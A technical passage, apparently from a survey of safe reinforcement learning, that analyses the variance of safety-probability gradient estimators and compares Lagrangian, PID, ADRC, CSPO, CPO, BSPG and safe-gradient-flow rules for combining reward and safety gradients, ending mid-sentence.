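The policy takes four risky actions per episode on average, while safe episodes contain slightly fewer, 3.838 on average. The gradient of the safety probability is therefore 0.818 × (3.838 − 4) ≈ −0.132. But the number of risky actions, $k$, has a standard deviation of about 1.8, eleven times the difference between the two averages. A safe episode with seven risky actions gives an estimate of +3, which pushes the policy towards more risk. The estimate reliably has the right sign only after averaging over a great many episodes.

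Unsafe episodes always give an estimate of zero, because a single unsafe step makes $f_T$ zero. This doesn't bias the average, but it wastes data. In the example, 18% of episodes are unsafe. If the risky action failed half the time instead, 88% would be. Chen and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that this slows convergence and left the problem to later work.

After an unsafe episode, the safety term is zero, so a learner that adds the reward gradient updates on the reward term alone. If the episode earned a high reward, the update makes its actions more likely. Only the average over many safe episodes corrects for this.

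### SPG-Actor-Critic

The 2023 paper reduces the waste by splitting the outcome at each action. For any step $t$,

$$f_T = f_t \, G_{t+1}.$$

When the policy chooses $a_t$, the first factor is already known. The second is still uncertain, and SPG-Actor-Critic replaces it with its expected value, the probability of staying safe from the next step to the end:

$$q_t(s_t,a_t) = \mathbb{E}[G_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t].$$

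The gradient becomes

$$\nabla_\theta P(\text{safe}) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} f_t\, q_t(s_t,a_t)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big].$$

The proof uses the law of total expectation. Averaging first over the futures that can follow a given history and action leaves the overall average unchanged. Chen and colleagues condition only on the current state and action, although $f_t$ also depends on earlier states. Conditioning on the whole history accounts for those states. The formula stays the same because, in a Markov decision process, the future depends on the past only through the current state.

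An unsafe episode now contributes to the gradient estimate, because every action before the violation keeps a positive weight and only the actions after it drop out. But the learner must also estimate $q_t$, using a critic for safety instead of reward.

Chen and colleagues support the claim of lower variance with a theorem that covers only part of the estimator. They prove that the sum of the weights $f_t q_t$ varies less than the sum of the weights $f_T$, but they leave out the scores that multiply these weights. They concede this and call the claim about the full estimator "merely an intuition".

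The omission makes a large difference in the example. An exact critic reduces the variance of the summed weights by 71%, from 59.6 to 17.6, but reduces the variance of the gradient estimate by only 12%, from 2.54 to 2.24. Most of the noise comes from the random number of risky actions, and the critic does little to reduce it as long as all its weights are positive and of similar size. At a given step, $q_t$ is only 5% lower for the risky action than for the cautious one.

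The theorem also does not extend easily to the full estimator. Averaging over futures cannot increase the variance of any single term in the sum, but the terms are correlated, and averaging can raise or lower their covariances.

### Adding a baseline

A baseline can reduce the noise in safety gradient estimates, as it does for reward gradients. Mestres and colleagues prove that the baseline can depend on the entire history before the action without biasing the estimate, so it can use the flag $f_t$ as well as the current state.

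The table compares six estimators and gives the number of episodes required for a standard error of 10% of the true gradient. In the main case, this number is the variance of a single-episode estimate divided by $(0.1 \times 0.132)^2$. $V_t$ is the probability that an episode in a safe state at step $t$ stays safe to the end, which is $0.99^{20-t}$ in the main case. The last two columns repeat the calculation with a risky action that fails 0.5% or 50% of the time, which makes the safety probability 98% or 12%.

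| Estimator | Weight on the score at step $t$ | Variance (5% failure) | Episodes (5%) | Episodes (0.5%) | Episodes (50%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPG-REINFORCE | $f_T$ | 2.54 | 14,500 | 1,270,000 | 1,240 |
| with baseline 1 | $f_T - 1$ | 0.62 | 3,600 | 29,300 | 5,400 |
| with the flag as baseline | $f_T - f_t$ | 0.34 | 1,930 | 17,100 | 1,570 |
| with a state-value baseline | $f_T - f_t V_t$ | 0.29 | 1,650 | 16,800 | 510 |
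| SPG-Actor-Critic, exact critic | $f_t q_t$ | 2.24 | 12,800 | 1,250,000 | 400 |
| with a state-value baseline | $f_t (q_t - V_t)$ | 0.0028 | 16 | 12 | 88 |

In the main case, subtracting a constant baseline of 1 reduces the required number of episodes from 14,500 to 3,600, whereas the exact critic alone reduces it only to 12,800. With this baseline, safe episodes contribute zero and unsafe ones contribute $4-k$. This uses the data better because unsafe episodes contain 4.73 risky actions on average, which is much further from the overall average of four than the average for safe episodes.

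Some implementations subtract such a baseline implicitly. Code that multiplies the scores by the constraint value, $f_T - 0.95$, is subtracting a baseline of 0.95. The variance in the example is then 0.57.

With the flag as the baseline, SPG-REINFORCE gives each action the same weight as an ordinary policy gradient for the first-violation cost from the previous section, provided that gradient counts only the costs that come after the action. The weight, $f_T - f_t$, is −1 for actions before the first violation and 0 for all others. A designer who uses that cost therefore already has a better estimator than plain SPG-REINFORCE and needs no special gradient formula.

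Combining an exact critic with a state-value baseline works much better than the other combinations. The estimator weights each action's score by its safety advantage. For a cautious action, this advantage is 0.01 times the probability of staying safe after the next step, and for a risky one it is −0.04 times that probability. The product of weight and score is negative for both actions, so every action before a violation pushes $\theta$ in the right direction, and 16 episodes are enough.

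How much a baseline or a critic helps depends on how safe the policy already is. When failures are rare, plain SPG-REINFORCE needs over a million episodes because nearly all episodes have the same weight, and adding a critic without a baseline hardly helps. When most episodes are unsafe, the exact critic alone does better than any of the baselines without a critic, and a baseline of 1 makes SPG-REINFORCE four times worse. A constant baseline should therefore follow the policy's current safety probability instead of staying at 1. Any training run that reaches a safety target of 95% or 99% will eventually have few failures, so it will need a baseline.

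The figure of 16 episodes assumes an exact critic. If all steps in the example were known to be alike, the 5% failure rate could be estimated by counting failures, but getting the standard error down to a tenth of that rate would take about 1,900 risky actions, or 475 episodes. A critic also needs this evidence, though it can collect it over many updates instead of starting again for each one.

A learned critic also introduces bias, which more episodes do not remove. If the critic estimates the chance that a risky action is safe at 97.5% instead of 95%, the estimated gradient is half its true size. If the critic ignores the action, it acts as a baseline and the expected safety gradient is zero. Such a critic could still predict the safety of episodes quite accurately, because the two actions in the example differ by only five percentage points. A low prediction error is therefore weak evidence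 that a safety critic is good enough, since the gradient depends on the differences between its estimates for actions in the same state.

### The original experiments

Chen and colleagues first tested SPG-REINFORCE in 2022 on a simulated navigation task. An agent had to cross a square map with five round obstacles in 20 steps. The policy drew a velocity from a Gaussian distribution, whose mean was a weighted sum of 1,681 fixed bump-shaped functions of the position. The reward was the negative squared distance to the goal. With a fixed multiplier of 6, the agent learned a safe path in 40,000 episodes. Chen and colleagues then tried multipliers from 0.5 to 14, which took up to two million episodes. Larger multipliers made the agent safer but reduced its reward. The experiment showed that the estimator can work but needs a lot of data, and it did not compare SPG-REINFORCE with other methods.

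The 2023 paper compares the two estimators on a similar map, with a target of 95% safe episodes, 250,000 training episodes and five independent runs. Both versions reached about 95% safety with similar returns. SPG-Actor-Critic reached that level faster and varied less between runs.

The multipliers in this experiment are harder to explain, since they settled at about 20 with SPG-REINFORCE and about 10 with SPG-Actor-Critic. At a solution, the multiplier balances the reward gradient against the safety gradient, so it should be the same for two accurate estimators that lead to the same policy. The critic may have overestimated the effect of actions on safety, or the two final policies may differ. Some of the gap may also come from early in training, because the published curves are averages over the training so far.

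The critic was a simple S-shaped function of the distance to the nearest obstacle, with two learned parameters. The paper does not specify whether this distance is measured before or after the agent's action. The distance before the action depends only on the state, so a critic based on it would give an expected safety gradient of zero, and the method could not work. The distance after the action also depends on the action, because in this task the current position and the chosen velocity fully determine the next position. The successful training suggests that the critic used the distance after the action.

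The second task was a lunar lander that had to keep its speed below 0.9 throughout an episode of up to 1,000 steps. A neural network with two hidden layers chose among four engine commands. Chen and colleagues trained each method ten times and tested each policy on 200 landings. The share of safe landings was 84.3% without a constraint, 89.0% with the cumulative constraint, 93.3% with SPG-REINFORCE and 95.3% with SPG-Actor-Critic, the only method to meet the 95% target. SPG-Actor-Critic also varied least between runs, and its return was close to that of the unconstrained lander.

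This is the paper's best evidence that the critic helps. The gain is larger than the 20-step example would suggest for a policy that is already mostly safe, possibly because an untrained lander breaks the speed limit on most landings, which is when a critic without a baseline helps most. However, the paper describes a safety critic only for the navigation task, so it is hard to tell what produced the improvement here.

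The last experiment used two navigation tasks from Safety Gym. The comparison methods were unconstrained DDPG and DDPG-Lagrangian, which adds a cumulative constraint with an adjustable multiplier. The table shows averages and standard deviations.

| Method | PointGoal1: return | PointGoal1: safety | CarGoal1: return | CarGoal1: safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 14.8 ± 5.2 | 80.6% ± 14.0 | 17.7 ± 2.9 | 79.9% ± 39.9 |
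| DDPG-Lagrangian | 5.6 ± 5.9 | 89.4% ± 14.4 | 7.9 ± 7.4 | 89.4% ± 29.8 |
| SPG-Actor-Critic | 6.8 ± 6.1 | 94.3% ± 5.3 | 14.6 ± 2.3 | 99.1% ± 2.0 |

The learner that used the SPG-Actor-Critic term in this experiment was the paper's own Safe Primal-Dual algorithm, which simulates an episode and takes a plain gradient step. The account of the experiment does not name the learner, but the paper's conclusion lists Safety Gym among the tests of that algorithm. Standard DDPG could not have used the term anyway, because its policy is deterministic. None of the original experiments therefore shows the safety gradient working inside PPO, SAC or DDPG.

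In CarGoal1, DDPG-Lagrangian has an average safety of 89.4% with a standard deviation of 29.8, close to the largest possible value of 30.8 for percentages with that average. A spread this large requires about a tenth of the results to be near 0% and nearly all the others to be near 100%. With ten training runs, a single failed run would produce this pattern. Most of the DDPG-Lagrangian results were then about as safe as those of SPG-Actor-Critic, and the ten-point gap reflects a rare failure. Avoiding such failures is valuable, but ten runs are too few to show that one method does so reliably.

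It is also unclear what the Safety Gym percentages measure. Chen and colleagues tested each of the ten policies five times. If each test was a single episode, the share of fully safe episodes would be a multiple of 2%, but the reported 94.3% and 99.1% are not. Either each test included many episodes, or the percentages measure something else, such as the share of safe steps.

### Gradients from a model of the dynamics

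The score-function approach treats the environment as a black box. With a model of the dynamics, a designer can instead calculate how a small change in an action would shift all later states. The difficulty is that the safety indicator jumps from 0 to 1 at the boundary and is flat everywhere else, so its derivative gives no direction. Peng, Duan and colleagues (2021), in *Model-based Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian*, replace the indicator with a smooth curve:

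$$\phi(z,\tau) = \frac{1+b_1\tau}{1+b_2\tau\,e^{-z/\tau}}.$$

Here $z$ is the margin to the safety limit, which is positive for safe states. The parameter $\tau$ controls the sharpness of the curve, and $b_1$ and $b_2$ are constants. Peng and colleagues multiply the values of $\phi$ over all steps of a simulated episode, average these products over many episodes, and differentiate the average through the model. Under mild conditions, this derivative approaches the true gradient of the safety probability as $\tau$ goes to zero, a result they take from earlier work on stochastic optimization.

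In practice they use a fixed $\tau$. A larger $\tau$ lets more episodes contribute to the gradient but distorts the boundary. In their simulated car-following task, the car had to stay more than 2 metres behind the one in front, and $\tau$ was 0.001. If the margin is in metres, the curve rises from almost 0 to almost 1 within about a centimetre, just on the unsafe side of the limit. Only episodes that pass through this narrow band contribute noticeably to the gradient, which may be one reason why they simulated 4,096 episodes per update. For a real wheeled robot they set $\tau$ to 0.07, which puts the midpoint of the curve about 24 centimetres inside the forbidden zone.

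With a required safety of 99.9%, the car reached the target within about 250 updates. Peng and colleagues report that this was at least five times faster than a version that used PPO to estimate the safety gradient without a model. They attribute the difference to the time the PPO version needed to learn an accurate cost critic. The wheeled robot, trained on a deliberately simple model, avoided a moving obstacle in five test scenarios, including two in which the experimenters steered the obstacle to block or hit the robot.

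This approach also works for deterministic policies, where SPG-REINFORCE and SPG-Actor-Critic do not apply. However, it requires continuous actions and a differentiable model that describes the real system well enough. It would not work in the 20-step example, because one cannot differentiate with respect to a choice between two discrete actions.

Chen and colleagues described their formula as the first explicit gradient. Their 2022 paper cites an earlier version of this work, *Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian for Chance Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021), as a method that provides an approximate gradient. The distinction is accurate, but an exact formula does not guarantee a more useful estimate. In the 20-step example, the SPG-REINFORCE estimate from 100 episodes has a standard error of 0.16, which is larger than the gradient itself, so a slightly biased estimate with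 little noise would be preferable.

### Work since 2025

*Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (Lu and Yi, 2026) extends the score-function approach to percentile constraints. It estimates the gradient of the violation probability by multiplying the summed scores by an indicator that equals 1 if the episode's total cost exceeded the budget. Apart from the sign, this estimator is SPG-REINFORCE with a baseline of 1. In a problem like the 20-step example, it would avoid most of the original formula's noise without a critic.

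Their paper also shows what an exact safety critic looks like for such constraints. It has to know the current state, the time and the remaining budget $b$. For a policy that picks action $a$, the violation probability satisfies

$$q(s,b,t) = \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\; q(s',b',t+1),$$

where $b'$ is the budget left after paying for the action. At the end of the episode, $q$ is 1 if the budget is overspent and 0 otherwise. The safe-so-far flag is the simplest case, with a budget that the first unsafe step uses up. Lu and Yi round the budget down and each cost up, so that the calculated probability errs on the side of caution.

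Lu and Yi's algorithm reduces the remaining noise by reusing information from earlier updates. It occasionally computes the gradient from a large batch of episodes. In between, it estimates only how much the gradient has changed since the last update, which is easier because consecutive policies are similar. Lu and Yi prove that, ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of environment steps required grows with the inverse cube of the tolerated error, so halving the error takes about eight times as much data.

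The proof guarantees approximate stationarity, meaning that the final policy nearly satisfies the conditions for a local optimum of the constrained problem, but it can still be far from the best policy. The proof assumes that the initial policy already satisfies a slightly tightened version of the constraint and that the scores are bounded. Lu and Yi tested this policy-gradient method only on synthetic problems. Their larger experiment, on controlling a battery in a simulated power grid, uses a separate algorithm that first estimates a model of the environment.

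## Combining the safety gradient with the reward gradient

A learner that has estimates of both gradients still needs a rule for combining them. Almost every such rule moves the policy along

$$\nabla J + w\,\nabla C,$$

and the main difference between rules is how they set the weight $w$. In the fork example, the two gradients cancel at $w = 20$. A good rule should therefore give a weight above 20 when the robot takes the shortcut on more than the permitted quarter of its trips, and below 20 when it has room to spare.

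For this, a rule needs the shortfall in safety, $v = c - C$, which is positive when the policy violates the limit. With a limit on cumulative cost, $v$ is the expected cost minus the limit. At the start, the robot takes the shortcut half the time and 90% of its trips are clean, so with a limit of 95%, $v$ is 0.05.

### A fixed penalty

The simplest rule keeps $w$ constant:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,(\nabla J + w\,\nabla C),$$

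where $\eta$ is the step size. This rule needs only the two gradients. Because it never uses the limit, an engineer with a 95% target has to train with several weights and measure the safety of each resulting policy.

A variant penalizes only the shortfall, by maximizing $J - \kappa\,[v]_+$, where $[v]_+$ is $v$ if positive and 0 otherwise. At the fork, every $\kappa$ above 20 gives the right answer, because each extra shortcut beyond a quarter of trips adds more penalty than reward, and below a quarter there is no penalty. This is an exact penalty, and it needs an estimate of the current safety level to determine whether the limit is violated. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) points out that the coefficient must be large enough, but that a large coefficient amplifies errors in the gradient estimate. With $\kappa = 100$, the weight at the fork jumps between 0 and 100 whenever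 the estimated safety crosses the limit.

### A multiplier updated after each episode

A primal-dual method adjusts the weight during training. After each policy update, it changes the multiplier by

$$\lambda \leftarrow [\lambda + \eta_\lambda\,\hat v\,]_+,$$

where $\hat v$ is an estimate of the shortfall. Chen and colleagues use a single episode for this estimate. With a 95% target, $\hat v$ is 0.95 after an unsafe episode and −0.05 after a safe one. An unsafe episode therefore raises $\lambda$ by 0.95 step sizes and a safe one lowers it by 0.05, so 19 safe episodes cancel one unsafe episode.

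The multiplier $\lambda$ can be slow to reach the right value. In their navigation task, Chen and colleagues started $\lambda$ at zero with a step size of 0.002. If half of all episodes were unsafe, $\lambda$ would rise by 0.0009 per episode on average and take about 22,000 episodes to reach 20. A larger step size would make $\lambda$ rise faster but also make it noisier.

Chen and colleagues prove three theorems about this algorithm, which share a demanding assumption. Before each change of the multiplier, the learner must find a policy whose Lagrangian value is within $\epsilon$ of the best possible value for the current $\lambda$. The theorems then show that:

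- the best multiplier found so far comes close to solving the dual problem, which is to find the multiplier that gives the lowest upper bound on the constrained return;
- the return, averaged over all policies in a long training run, is at least the best constrained return minus $\eta_\lambda(1-\delta)^2/2 + \epsilon$;
- the safety probability, averaged in the same way, is at least $1-\delta$, provided that some policy exceeds the target by a margin.

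With a step size of 0.002, the term $\eta_\lambda(1-\delta)^2/2$ is only 0.0009, so the guarantee on return depends almost entirely on $\epsilon$. Nobody knows how large $\epsilon$ is for a neural network. The theorems also do not cover the experiments, because the experiments take only one policy step per multiplier update.

Even when the assumption holds, the guarantees are only about averages. Suppose the learner at the fork fully optimizes the policy at each update. While $\lambda$ is below 20, the robot always takes the shortcut, 80% of trips are clean, and $\lambda$ rises by an average of 0.15 times the step size per update. Once $\lambda$ exceeds 20, the robot never takes the shortcut, every trip is clean, and $\lambda$ falls by 0.05 times the step size per update. The algorithm therefore spends a quarter of its updates on the first policy and three quarters on the second. The average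 safety is exactly 95% and the average return is 7, as the theorems require. But the policy the engineer deploys at the end will be either too dangerous or needlessly cautious.

One part of the analysis holds for any learner. Adding up the multiplier updates shows that, over $K$ episodes,

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \hat v_k \;\le\; \frac{\lambda_K - \lambda_0}{\eta_\lambda K}.$$

This follows from the update alone, regardless of how well the learner optimizes the policy. Chen and colleagues' proof that $\lambda$ does not keep growing assumes near-complete optimization. If the multipliers in their navigation task ended at about 20 for SPG-REINFORCE and 10 for SPG-Actor-Critic after 250,000 episodes, the average shortfall was at most 4 and 2 percentage points, respectively, so at least 91% and 93% of training episodes were safe.

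### Why the weight can cycle

Taking one small policy step per multiplier step does not solve the problem at the fork. With exact gradients and very small steps, $\lambda$ starts at 0 and rises because too few trips are clean. Until $\lambda$ reaches 20, the policy still moves towards the shortcut. By the time $p$ has returned to its starting value of one half, $\lambda$ has reached 40, twice its correct value, and the robot then becomes far too cautious. $\lambda$ then falls, but the policy doesn't move towards the shortcut again until $\lambda$ is below 20. After the first cycle, $\lambda$ swings between 0 and 40 forever.

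The swings happen because the multiplier responds with a delay. It is a sum of past shortfalls, so it peaks just when the policy has become safe enough. The fork is an extreme case, because every extra point of safety reduces the return by the same amount. If each point reduces the return by more than the last, the swings gradually disappear.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues show that for some constrained problems, no fixed weighting of the rewards produces the right policy, so the difficulty is not specific to primal-dual training. They propose state-augmented constrained reinforcement learning, which gives the policy the multiplier as an extra input and keeps updating the multiplier after deployment. At the fork, the robot would then switch routes whenever $\lambda$ crossed 20 and take the shortcut on a quarter of its trips. This uses the cycle deliberately, but the robot must detect its own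 violations during operation, and the method controls only the average over many trips.

### Feedback control of the multiplier

The usual remedy for the swings comes from control engineering. As Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, explain, the ordinary multiplier update is an integral controller, which responds only to the accumulated error. A PID controller also responds to the current error (the proportional term) and to its trend (the derivative term):

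$$\lambda_k = \Big[K_p\, v_k + K_i \sum_{j\le k} v_j + K_d\,(v_k - v_{k-1})\Big]_+.$$

The proportional term increases the weight as soon as a violation appears and removes the increase when the violation ends. At the fork, this damps the cycle, so the policy and multiplier settle at the right values. The rule needs a reasonably accurate estimate of the current shortfall, because the proportional and derivative terms pass noise in that estimate directly to the policy update. A large multiplier can also cause very large policy steps, so Zhang and colleagues divide the combined objective by $1+\lambda$, as in earlier PID work.

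Their own method, ADRC (active disturbance rejection control), has two additions. The first is a moving target $r$, which starts at the current cost and approaches the limit smoothly. For example, suppose the cost starts at 60 with no trend, the limit is 25, and the target's speed parameter is 0.1 per update. The target is then about 51 after 10 updates, 39 after 20 and 26 after 50. The second addition is an observer, which estimates the combined effect of everything apart from the multiplier that changes the cost. With $e$ for the cost minus the target, the complete rule is

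$$\lambda = (k_1 + \omega k_2)\,e + (k_2+\omega)\,\dot e + \omega k_1\!\int\! e\,dt - \ddot r,$$

where dots stand for rates of change, $k_1$ and $k_2$ are gains, and $\omega$ controls how fast the observer responds. The printed algorithm has $k_1$ instead of $k_2$ in the derivative term, so anyone implementing it should check which one they are using.

The observer's estimate no longer appears separately in this formula, which is now a PID controller with a moving target and an extra term for the target's acceleration. Any advantage over ordinary PID must therefore come from the target or from the gains, which ADRC adjusts through $\omega$ during training. These gains can differ greatly from the baseline's. The PID baseline had proportional, integral and derivative gains of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.01. With Zhang and colleagues' default settings and $\omega = 1$, ADRC would correspond to gains of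 0.11, 0.1 and 1.01.

In RacecarGoal, a simulated driving task with a cost limit of 25, ADRC had a lower violation rate during training than the ordinary multiplier or PID. With PPO, the rate averaged over five runs was 81% for the ordinary multiplier, 72% for PID and 47% for ADRC. With TRPO, the rates were 64%, 49% and 34%. Results varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 19 to 25 percentage points for the three PPO versions.

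Zhang and colleagues also tested how much the gains matter in RacecarGoal by varying each ADRC gain over two orders of magnitude and comparing the violation rates with that of a single PID setting.

| Gain varied | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | PID | Ordinary multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $k_1$, with PPO | 70.0% | 33.1% | 20.4% | 79.3% | 84.4% |
| $k_2$, with TRPO | 28.6% | 38.3% | 39.1% | 44.6% | 87.3% |

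Every ADRC setting had a lower violation rate than PID, but ADRC's rate ranged from 20% to 70% depending on $k_1$, so the method still needs tuning. The comparison also doesn't show how PID would perform with other gains. At $k_1 = 0.01$, the average cost was 15.4, well below the limit of 25, and the test results don't include returns, so part of the improvement may come from extra caution. Differences between runs also matter, since TRPO with the ordinary multiplier had a violation rate of 87% in this test but averaged 64% in the main experiment.

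An ablation suggests that the moving target and the observer gain $\omega$ both reduce violations. With PPO, the violation rate rose from 33% to 65% without the moving target and to 54% without $\omega$.

The theoretical guarantee applies to a simplified model, in which the multiplier directly slows the growth of the cost and the other influences change at a limited speed. In that model, the cost stays within a band around the target, and a faster observer narrows the band. Zhang and colleagues state that they do not claim safety for individual episodes or convergence to the best policy.

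### Adding a quadratic penalty

An augmented Lagrangian method keeps the multiplier and adds a quadratic penalty on the constraint error. At the fork, subtracting a multiple of $v^2$ breaks the tie between policies at $\lambda = 20$ and leaves the policy that takes the shortcut a quarter of the time as the only maximum. A small change in $\lambda$ then moves the best policy slightly instead of switching it from one extreme to the other.

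Constraint-Sensitive Policy Optimization (CSPO), the method of Belouadah and colleagues, penalizes only violations and scales the penalty to the local slope of the constraint. They start from the smallest parameter change that would remove a fraction $\alpha$ of the shortfall if safety changed linearly:

$$\Delta\theta = -\alpha\,\frac{v}{\|\nabla v\|^2}\,\nabla v.$$

Instead of taking this step directly, they add a penalty with the same gradient. The total weight on safety becomes

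$$w = \lambda + \alpha\,\frac{[v]_+}{\|\nabla v\|^2}.$$

The extra part works like the proportional term of a PID controller that switches off when the policy is safe. The weight is larger where safety changes slowly with the parameters and smaller where it changes quickly, to avoid overshooting.

At the start of the fork example, $\|\nabla v\|$ is 0.05, so the extra weight is $20\alpha$. If $\lambda$ has reached 10, an ordinary primal-dual update still moves towards the shortcut. With $\alpha = 0.85$, the value that Belouadah and colleagues used for locomotion, the total weight is $10 + 17 = 27$ and the policy immediately becomes safer. With $\alpha = 0.3$, their value for navigation, the total weight is $10 + 6 = 16$ and the update still moves towards the shortcut.

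Belouadah and colleagues prove that the extra penalty leaves the KKT points of the constrained problem unchanged. These policies meet the first-order conditions for a constrained optimum, which roughly means that no small change improves the return without violating the limit. They also show that the algorithm approaches such a point under smoothness and step-size conditions. If a violation is large enough, the next update reduces it, provided the step is small enough. A larger $\alpha$ extends this result to smaller violations, but these results do not guarantee safety throughout training.

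The experiments compared CSPO with 11 other methods on nine tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a collection of simulated robot tasks, with a cost limit of 25. The table shows return and cost for the variants relevant to the choice of rule. APPO is an earlier PPO method with a multiplier and a quadratic penalty that does not depend on the slope.

| Task | Ordinary multiplier | PID | APPO | CSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
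| Ant | 3,134 / 24.3 | 3,190 / 25.3 | 2,961 / 24.5 | 3,232 / 24.5 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,841 / 24.6 | 2,798 / 24.2 | 1,771 / 23.1 | 2,008 / 15.5 |
| Hopper | 607 / 22.6 | 1,579 / 21.4 | 1,230 / 23.6 | 1,692 / 7.1 |
| CarGoal | 27.7 / 26.8 | 6.2 / 24.6 | 26.0 / 25.0 | 27.1 / 24.0 |
| PointButton | 9.1 / 24.1 | 1.4 / 24.0 | 9.0 / 25.2 | 10.2 / 24.4 |
| PointGoal | 21.8 / 22.0 | 6.4 / 25.1 | 23.1 / 24.3 | 23.8 / 23.7 |

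CSPO was the most consistent of the four and kept the cost within the limit in all these tasks. Its advantage over APPO in the navigation tasks was modest, and in PointGoal the reported uncertainties overlap. PID varied much more between tasks. It was the best of the four in HalfCheetah, but in the three navigation tasks it lost most of the return while keeping the cost near the limit. This supports the common complaint that PID gains that suit one task can fail in another.

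Dividing by the squared slope requires an accurate gradient. In the 20-step example of the previous section, the squared SPG-REINFORCE estimate from 100 episodes averages about 2.5 times the true value because of noise, so the correction would typically be much too weak. Belouadah and colleagues acknowledge that noisy cost gradients make the scaling less effective, and in practice they smooth and clip the scaling.

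### Trust regions and projections

CPO (constrained policy optimization, 2017) enforces the limit within each update instead of through a multiplier that carries over. In simplified form, it chooses the parameter change $\Delta$ by solving

$$\max_\Delta\; \nabla J\cdot\Delta \quad \text{subject to} \quad v + \nabla v\cdot\Delta \le 0,\quad \text{KL} \le \delta_{\text{KL}}.$$

KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how much the action probabilities change. The last condition defines a trust region in which the linear approximation should be reasonable. CPO needs the current safety level, both gradients, and an estimate of how the parameters affect the action probabilities. PCPO, a related method, first takes a reward step and then projects the result back onto the set of safe policies.

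At the fork, safety falls by 0.05 per unit of $\theta$ at $\theta = 0$, so the linear constraint requires moving $\theta$ from 0 to −1. The true safety at −1 is 94.6%, slightly below the target, because the slope changes between the two points. A second step brings it to 94.99%. If the trust region is too small for the first step, the learner needs several updates to become safe.

The original theory's guarantees require idealized assumptions and can be weak at realistic settings. For example, Zhang and colleagues use a bound on how much the expected cost can change in a trust-region update, $\frac{2B}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{2\delta_{\text{KL}}}$, where $B$ is the largest possible discounted cost of an episode. With a discount of 0.99 and a KL limit of 0.01, the bound is about $28B$, which is uninformative because the cost can never exceed $B$.

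In Belouadah and colleagues' experiments, CPO's final cost was slightly above the limit of 25 in several tasks, including PointGoal (26.9) and CarGoal (27.4), and well above it in CarButton (33.3). They also describe trust-region methods as computationally demanding, because each update requires approximately solving a quadratic problem and then searching for an acceptable step length.

Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient (BSPG) uses projection without a trust region. Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, remove the part of the reward gradient that would change the cost and add a separate term that moves the cost towards its limit:

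$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \nabla J - \frac{\nabla J\cdot\nabla v}{\|\nabla v\|^2}\,\nabla v \;-\; \eta_b\, v\,\frac{\nabla v}{\|\nabla v\|}.$$

The first two terms together improve the return while leaving the cost unchanged to first order. The last term lowers the cost when it exceeds the limit and raises it when it is below the limit. The weight on safety is again implicit in the formula, but the learner recalculates it at each step, which avoids the delay of an accumulated multiplier. At the fork, this weight equals 20 plus a correction proportional to $v$, and the policy reaches the correct solution without cycling.

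Fan and colleagues use a theorem to justify raising the cost of a safe policy: if every optimal unconstrained policy exceeds the cost allowance, every optimal constrained policy uses the full allowance. When that condition fails, the update can lower the return. Suppose the shortcut earned only 5, so that the detour was both safer and more rewarding. The update above would still push the robot towards taking the shortcut on a quarter of its trips, and its return would drop from 6 to 5.75.

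Fan and colleagues prove that, with exact gradients and under regularity conditions, the policy converges to the limit from either side. In a Safety Gymnasium navigation task, their method earned more reward and stayed closer to the limit than the methods they compared it with. Because the policy stays so close, noise in the estimates will sometimes make it violate the limit. To avoid this, an engineer can aim for a stricter limit than the real one.

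### The robust safe gradient flow

The method of Mestres and colleagues starts from the reward gradient and changes it as little as possible. At each update, it finds the direction $\xi$ that solves

$$\min_\xi\; \tfrac12\|\xi - \nabla J\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \alpha v + \nabla v\cdot\xi + \tfrac{\beta}{2}\|\xi\|^2 \le 0,$$

and then moves the parameters by $h\,\xi$, where $h$ is the step size. Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positive constants, and this $\alpha$ is unrelated to the one in CSPO. The method needs both gradients and the current shortfall.

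The permitted directions form a ball with centre $-\nabla v/\beta$, so the solution is the point in the ball closest to the reward gradient, which a short formula gives. When the policy is well within the safety limit, the ball is large and may contain the reward gradient, in which case the method uses that gradient unchanged. When the policy is at the limit, the zero step lies on the surface of the ball, and every other permitted direction makes the policy safer to first order. When the policy is unsafe, the ball excludes the zero step, so the policy has to become safer. If the violation is too large for any direction to satisfy the condition, the method ignores reward and takes the step $-\nabla v/\beta$.

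At the start of the fork example, the reward gradient is +1. With $\alpha = 0.01$ and $\beta = 1$, the permitted values of $\xi$ run from −0.089 to −0.011. The method picks −0.011, so the policy moves slowly away from the shortcut.

The constraint in this problem leads directly to a safety guarantee. If the slope of $v$ changes at a rate of at most $L$, then

$$v_{\text{new}} \le v + h\,\nabla v\cdot\xi + \tfrac{L h^2}{2}\|\xi\|^2 \le (1-\alpha h)\,v - \tfrac{h}{2}(\beta - L h)\|\xi\|^2.$$

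For $h$ below both $\beta/L$ and $1/\alpha$, the new shortfall is at most $(1-\alpha h)v$. Each update therefore keeps a safe policy safe and makes an unsafe one safer.

The weight each rule gives at the start of the fork example shows how quickly that rule would respond. Any weight above 20 makes the robot safer immediately.

| Rule | Initial weight on safety | Needs besides the two gradients |
|---|---|---|
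| Fixed penalty | Chosen in advance | Nothing |
| Primal-dual | 0 | Current safety level |
| PID | $0.05\,(K_p + K_i)$ | Current safety level and its history |
| CSPO, $\lambda = 0$, $\alpha = 0.85$ | 17 | Current safety level |
| CPO | Above 20 | Current safety level and a trust region |
| BSPG | $20 + \eta_b$ | Current safety level |
| Robust safe gradient flow | 26 | Current safety level |

### Guarantees with biased estimates

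The derivation above uses exact values. For biased estimates such as PPO's, Mestres and colleagues give the margin of their weaker guarantee explicitly. Let $\zeta$ be the largest bias in the estimated safety level, $\tilde\zeta$ the largest bias in any component of the estimated safety gradient, $d$ the number of parameters, and $\varepsilon$ an allowance for sampling error. With high probability, the shortfall after $t$ updates with a constant step size is at most

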